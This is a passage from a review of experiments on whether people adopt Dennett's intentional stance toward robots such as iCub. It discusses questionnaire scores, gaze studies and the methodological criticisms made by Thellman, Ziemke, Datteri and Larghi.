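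Scores rose after the lecture, although the researchers had expected them to fall. The average rose from 34.47 to 41.67 for the 56 art students and from 34.97 to 41.79 for the 78 students at scientific and technical schools. Among the 37 from schools with a technical curriculum, it rose from 39.77 to 53.86.

Roselli and colleagues suggest that familiarity makes people like robots more and see them as more similar to themselves. They also considered whether the students had started to imagine a human operator controlling iCub. To check, they compared stories in which iCub interacts with a human with stories in which it is alone, and scores rose for both. This does not rule out an imagined operator, who could be controlling iCub in either kind of story.

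The experiment had no comparison group that skipped the lecture, and the students judged different stories before and after it. Story averages ranged from 10 to 78, so if the second set of stories was slightly more mentalistic, scores could rise by seven points without anyone changing their mind. The experiment does not support the view that explaining robots makes people stop attributing intentions to them, but it is not good evidence for the opposite view either.

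### What the robot does, and who seems to control it

Abubshait and colleagues think a system's behaviour is the crucial factor in which stance people take. If so, people should be more inclined to explain a robot's behaviour in mental terms after watching it move like a human. Marchesi, Bossi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *I Am Looking for Your Mind*, with iCub apparently playing solitaire on a laptop and occasionally glancing at videos on another screen. In one session iCub replayed a real person's varied eye and head movements, and in the other it repeated a single pattern. Each participant watched both sessions and answered half of the questionnaire after each.

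Across the 34 people analysed, the average score was 43.80 after the machine-like behaviour and 43.44 after the human-like behaviour, so the movements made no difference. The researchers note that the first session may have influenced answers in the second. It may also matter that this iCub ignored its audience, since scores did rise after people watched films with a robot that greeted them and laughed along.

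The researchers found an effect only when they set aside the 13 people with middling scores and sorted the other participants' answers into mechanistic and mentalistic. The remaining 21 participants more often chose the kind of explanation that matched the behaviour they had just watched. The researchers also measured pupils, which widen with mental effort. In the nine people with a mechanistic bias, pupils widened more when the answer matched the robot's behaviour, perhaps because these people were working what they had seen into their judgement. The 12 with a mentalistic bias showed no reliable pattern, and the researchers suggest that they stuck to their first impression. If so, some people switch stance more readily than others, but groups of nine and 12 are too small to establish this, and the unchanged average in the full sample deserves more weight.

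People's expectations also affect how they interpret behaviour. Schellen and Wykowska describe an experiment in which participants judged an on-screen character more human when its gaze fit the strategy they had been told it was following. A newer experiment varied the expectation by telling people either that a human produced the behaviour or that an AI did.

In *The influence of human agency beliefs on ascribing gaze-signalled communicative intent* (2025), Hechler, Tidoni and colleagues analysed data from 125 people who watched a virtual character look at three objects in a building task. On each trial, they decided whether the character was asking for a block or just inspecting the objects, and gave it a block if they thought it was asking. For half of the experiment, they believed that the character's gaze came from recordings of human eye movements, and for the other half, they believed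 that an AI had generated it.

Gaze had a large effect. Participants gave a block on about 98% of trials when the character made eye contact and looked at the same object twice, and on about 40% when it did neither. Whether they believed the gaze was human had no overall effect. Hechler and colleagues emphasise that people were more willing to see a request in ambiguous gaze if they thought it was human, but the differences were tiny: 61.4% against 59.9% for a repeated look without eye contact, and 77.3% against 76.6% for eye contact without a repeated look. Neither difference was significant on its own. Participants had expected the human version to communicate better, so they had taken in the instructions.

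The researchers suggest that people may have taken the intentional stance toward both versions by default, perhaps because AI now seems more capable or because eye contact triggers the stance automatically. But the task alone may have produced the result. Participants had to judge on every trial whether the character wanted a block, so they had to consider its intentions whatever they believed about the source of those intentions. No participant saw a version they believed to be a simple fixed program, a belief that had weakened gaze-following in Wiese and colleagues' experiments. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether people now regard AI much as they regard a human or would have answered the same way about any pair of moving eyes.

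## Do the experiments measure the intentional stance?

Critics of these experiments say that what researchers record when people look at robots differs from the intentional stance as Dennett defined it. Some of these differences are only problems of measurement, but others give reason to doubt that Dennett's three stances fully describe how people think about machines.

### Four questions about robot minds

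Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, separate four questions that they think researchers often confuse:

1. Do robots have minds?
2. Do people think that robots have minds?
3. What kinds of mental states do people ascribe to robots?
4. Is it useful for people to predict a robot's behaviour by ascribing mental states to it?

An answer to one of these questions need not settle the others. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, give the example of a film in which Donald Duck angrily chases two chipmunks who are after his pancakes. Viewers follow the plot by ascribing anger to Donald, but they don't have to believe he exists.

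Thellman and Ziemke say that two papers Wykowska co-wrote mix up these questions. In 2012, Wiese and colleagues wrote that adopting the intentional stance depends on deciding whether an agent is capable of having intentions. This makes the stance depend on what people believe about robot minds. In 2015, Wykowska and colleagues wrote that it seems very important to know whether what one is watching has a mind. This brings in the first question, whether robots actually have minds, although an onlooker's predictions depend on how she sees the robot, whether or not it has one.

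Marchesi and colleagues' 2019 "as if" reading answers part of this charge. If people can treat a robot as if it had beliefs while thinking it has none, they can take the stance without settling either of the first two questions. The InStance questionnaire fits this reading, since none of its items is about whether iCub has a mind. Finding out what people believe requires a separate measure. In a pilot with 66 people, Thellman, Datteri and Ziemke (2026) tested one that distinguishes realist, anti-realist and agnostic views of robot minds.

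The "as if" reading does not help the experiments that varied what participants believed about who controlled a robot's eyes. Schellen and Wykowska wrote that believing one's partner is human implies adopting the intentional stance. That is probably right, but the experiments also depend on people not adopting the stance when they believe a machine is in control. Dennett's chess player adopts it toward an opponent she knows is a computer. Participants who believed a machine controlled the eyes may have done the same. This possibility weakens the evidence that the stance supports social attunement, but it does not show that the proposal is false.

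A brain-imaging study by Chaminade and colleagues (2012) has the same problem. According to Datteri, participants played rock, paper, scissors against a human, a humanoid robot and a random number generator. The researchers told them that the robot was intelligent and had a strategy for winning. Two brain areas associated with thinking about minds responded only to the human, and the researchers concluded that people had not taken the intentional stance toward the robot. But a player who hears that her opponent has a strategy may well try to work out what it wants to do next, and less activity in those areas doesn't rule this out.

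Experimenters have mostly neglected the fourth question, which Thellman and Ziemke consider the central one. Someone who chooses between two descriptions of three photographs already knows what iCub did, so her choice can't show whether ascribing beliefs would have helped her predict it. In the questionnaire's defence, Dennett's stance is a way of explaining behaviour as well as predicting it. But wrongly predicting a robot's behaviour can have serious consequences for a user, whereas explaining a photograph badly has none for the participant.

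Thellman and Ziemke would use false-belief tasks instead, like the story of Sally and Anne but with a robot in Sally's place. They expect people will sometimes find it harder to keep track of what a robot has noticed than what a person has. On a busy street, one robot might detect objects through walls, another might be unable to see through glass, and a third might have roughly human senses. Someone dealing with all three would have to remember what each could have noticed. They suspect that people start from what they can see themselves and adjust from there.

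The false-belief task cannot distinguish a belief from stored coordinates, but this matters little for Thellman and Ziemke, who ask how well people predict what robots do. The task would measure how well people keep track of what a robot has registered, while the questionnaire measures which kind of explanation they prefer. Researchers would need both to find out whether people who prefer mentalistic explanations also predict robots better.

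### Two observers and a vacuum cleaner

Datteri argues that the tests capture only half of the stance. Dennett's first step is to treat the thing as a rational agent, and none of the tests measures whether people do so. This omission matters because people can ascribe beliefs and desires to a robot without expecting it to act rationally on them, which Datteri uses a robotic vacuum cleaner to show.

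When a robot vacuum cleaner's battery light comes on and it turns toward the kitchen, two observers might both say that it believes its battery is low, believes the docking station is in the kitchen, and wants to recharge. To predict what it will do from these beliefs and desires, each observer also needs an assumption about how they lead to action. One might assume that the machine will do whatever is most rational given its beliefs and desires, while the other assumes a fixed rule that if it wants to recharge and believes the docking station is in a certain room, it will turn toward that room.

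So far both observers expect the machine to carry on to the kitchen. But the second observer may also assume other regularities. Suppose she has noticed that the machine turns all the way round and stops at the edge of rugs, and there is a rug in the hall. She expects it to do that again. The first observer expects it to cross the rug or go around it, since stopping would leave it with a flat battery. Both would still say that it wants to recharge, and both could move a questionnaire slider to the mentalistic end.

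The regularities the second observer relies on don't have to be sensible. She might assume that if a robot believes that today is laundry day and that every Friday is laundry day, it will conclude that today is Friday. This inference is a fallacy, because Tuesdays could be laundry days too, but she can still use it to predict what the robot will believe.

The two observers would be hard to tell apart in practice. If the vacuum cleaner heads away from the kitchen, the first observer can still treat it as rational by attributing another belief to it, such as that the dining room has a more powerful docking station. Datteri acknowledges this. An experimenter would therefore have to establish what participants think the robot believes before showing them what it does.

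Dennett also declines to define rationality, so "the most rational action" gives no exact prediction to test. Datteri accepts that researchers would have to pick a narrow definition, and suggests adapting the infant experiment by Gergely and colleagues, in which acting rationally meant taking the shortest available path. But the infants may have anticipated the action without ascribing beliefs, so a version for robots could include an obstacle that iCub could not have seen. Someone who expected iCub to reach around an obstacle it had seen, but straight into one it had not, would be taking its beliefs into account as well as its goal. The situations would have to be unfamiliar, so that participants could not rely on regularities they had already noticed.

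The questionnaire may capture a little more about whether people see robots as rational than Datteri allows. A person who agrees that iCub leaned over to look at its opponent's cards has understood leaning as a sensible way to see them. But this credits iCub with only minimal rationality, and the person may have no idea what it would do if the opponent hid the cards.

The objection matters more for some behaviours than for others. Datteri concedes that rationality may be less important for quick reactions such as following a gaze, so Perez-Osorio and Wykowska could keep their proposal about attunement largely unchanged if they described it as a proposal about ascribing mental states. Rationality matters more to a pedestrian deciding whether to step in front of a self-driving car, because she may think the car wants to avoid hurting her and still doubt that it will act on that desire.

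The objection also applies to the theory, because it concerns what people do when their predictions fail. According to Marchesi and colleagues, people can then switch from the intentional stance to the design or physical stance. But Datteri's second observer can keep ascribing the same beliefs and desires to the vacuum cleaner and add a regularity about rugs.

### Tracking a hand and cheating at cards

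The questionnaire is based on the assumption that a mechanistic explanation leaves out mental states. Datteri doubts this. In one example story, a girl points at a ball and iCub hands it to her. The mentalistic description is that iCub understood that she wanted the ball, and the mechanistic one is that it tracked her hand movements. But to track a hand, iCub needs an internal representation that changes as the hand moves, and such a representation is close to what philosophers mean by a mental state with content. Someone who chooses "tracked" may therefore be ascribing a simple kind of mind to iCub.

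The opposite problem arises when iCub plays cards. Its opponent looks away, and iCub leans toward the cards and then sits back. Participants choose whether iCub was trying to cheat or lost its balance for a moment. Losing one's balance involves no mental state, so that description is mechanistic, as intended. But someone who chooses "cheat" may still think of iCub as a mechanism in which a desire to win reliably produces a glance at the cards. In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska add that the immorality of cheating may itself affect how human iCub seems. They also acknowledge that the opposition between mentalistic and mechanistic reasoning is "only an assumption".

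Marchesi and colleagues have a partial defence. They set out to study only the explicit mental states that people report with phrases such as "believes that" and "desires that". Tracking is not obviously one of these, so the item about the ball may work as they intended. But then a low score shows only that a participant avoided talk of beliefs and desires. She may have taken the design stance or had some other view of iCub's mind.

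Larghi and Datteri, in *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems*, describe what that other view might be. In their example, John asks a smart speaker for Rihanna's "Umbrella", and it plays Bob Dylan's "Visions of Johanna". John might take the intentional stance and suppose that the speaker believed he wanted the Dylan song. Or he might suppose that the speaker recorded his voice, turned it into text and sent the text to a search program, and that one of these steps went wrong. Larghi and Datteri call the second explanation "folk-cognitivist" because it resembles the way cognitive scientists divide the human mind into parts that process information.

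John's second explanation involves no beliefs, desires or rationality, so it is not an example of the intentional stance. Larghi and Datteri also distinguish it from the design stance, which it resembles, in two ways. First, John ascribes representations that are about something, such as his request, and on their reading of Dennett only the intentional stance does that. Second, he can describe each part's inputs and outputs without saying what the part is for, while function is central to the design stance.

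The first difference depends on a strict reading of Dennett. A player who works through a chess program by hand must keep track of symbols that stand for pieces and squares, and Dennett counts this as the design stance. If the design stance can include representations, his three stances may be enough to cover John's explanation. The questionnaire would still have a problem, because it treats design explanations as free of mental states. Larghi (2025) observes in *Rethinking the design stance* that researchers who study how people interact with robots have usually done the same.

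It is not yet clear how often people think in this way. In *Mentalistic stances towards robots* (2024), Larghi and Datteri support their proposal with explanations of robots' behaviour from a project with children. For adults, they note that words like "data" and "memory" are now part of everyday speech, but they accept that the idea needs testing. Thellman and Ziemke describe an experiment by Fiala and colleagues (2014) in which people could say either that a robot "identified" the location of a box or that it "knew" the location, and preferred "identified". Fiala and colleagues interpreted this as a refusal to ascribe mental states, but Larghi and Datteri could interpret it as a preference for describing the robot as an information processor.

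### What the team concedes, and its revised test

Wykowska's group acknowledges several limits that concern only the measurement. Schellen and Wykowska note that the questionnaire shows only one type of robot, although people perceive different robots very differently. It also records what people think about pictures, which may not match how they react to a robot in the room.

Earlier methods also had weaknesses. Schellen and Wykowska describe a study of mobile bins that rolled toward litter, twisted and bowed. Children often put the litter in, which the researchers took as a sign that the children had ascribed intentions to the bins. Another team relied on whether players felt deceived by a robot's unexpected behaviour in a game. A third asked people which of Dennett's stances they had taken toward a remote-controlled chair. This method requires some knowledge of Dennett and trust in people's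 reports about their own thinking. Galvez and Hanono (2024) screened 501 papers on measuring how people ascribe mental states to humanoid robots, included 11 in their review, and found that the field still had no standard instrument.

The 2019 study also had no human comparison. Marchesi and colleagues tried to make one by photographing a person with iCub's restricted posture and expression. But participants found the task strange and the person robotic, and descriptions such as "calibration of motors" make little sense for a human. A robot without human features would not work either, because a robot with no eyes could hardly be "surprised to see" something. The average score of 41 therefore can't show whether people take the intentional stance toward iCub less often than toward a person, or more often than toward a vacuum cleaner.

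Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke used a different method, which allows a comparison with humans. Participants judged pictures and descriptions of a human or a humanoid robot doing things such as baking a cake. They explained both agents' behaviour by mental causes to a similar degree, though they were less confident about the robot. But they did not have to choose between a mentalistic explanation and a mechanistic one, so the study does not directly contrast the intentional stance with the design stance. Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026) propose a platform that explains a robot's behaviour in mentalistic terms, so that researchers can study how readily people accept such explanations without relying on a humanlike appearance.

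In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska tried to improve the questionnaire. They gave the 34 stories to 353 French speakers and removed two that some participants found confusing. They then discarded stories that did not fit statistically with the others until 12 remained, six with iCub interacting with a human and six with iCub alone. The social stories averaged 50.8 and the solitary ones 30.6. A second group of 135 people, who saw only these 12 stories, gave almost the same averages.

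The revised test is shorter, and researchers can use it to score social and solitary scenes separately. That is an improvement, because a single average hides a gap of about 20 points between them. It is less certain that the two sets of scenes measure different things. People who scored high on one tended to score high on the other, and a model with two separate scores fitted the second group's answers only slightly better than a model with one.

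The revised test still has the problem of relying on one robot. In the first group, people with higher scores also tended to see iCub as more of an agent, with correlations of about 0.4 for both sets of stories. The second group rated a different humanoid, either NAO or Pepper, and the correlations fell to 0.22 for the social stories and 0.08 for the solitary ones. The test may therefore measure how people see iCub more than a general tendency to take the intentional stance toward robots. All three robots look somewhat human, so the results don't show how people see a robotic arm.

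*The Intentional Stance Test-2* also has a problem with one of its validity checks. In the introduction, the researchers predict that people who enjoy mental effort will score lower, because they will work out a more accurate mechanical explanation. They in fact scored slightly higher, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.26. The researchers then present this as the result they expected, arguing that such people look for ways to make behaviour predictable. Either explanation is plausible, but the correlation does little to validate the test if the opposite result would also have counted in its favour.
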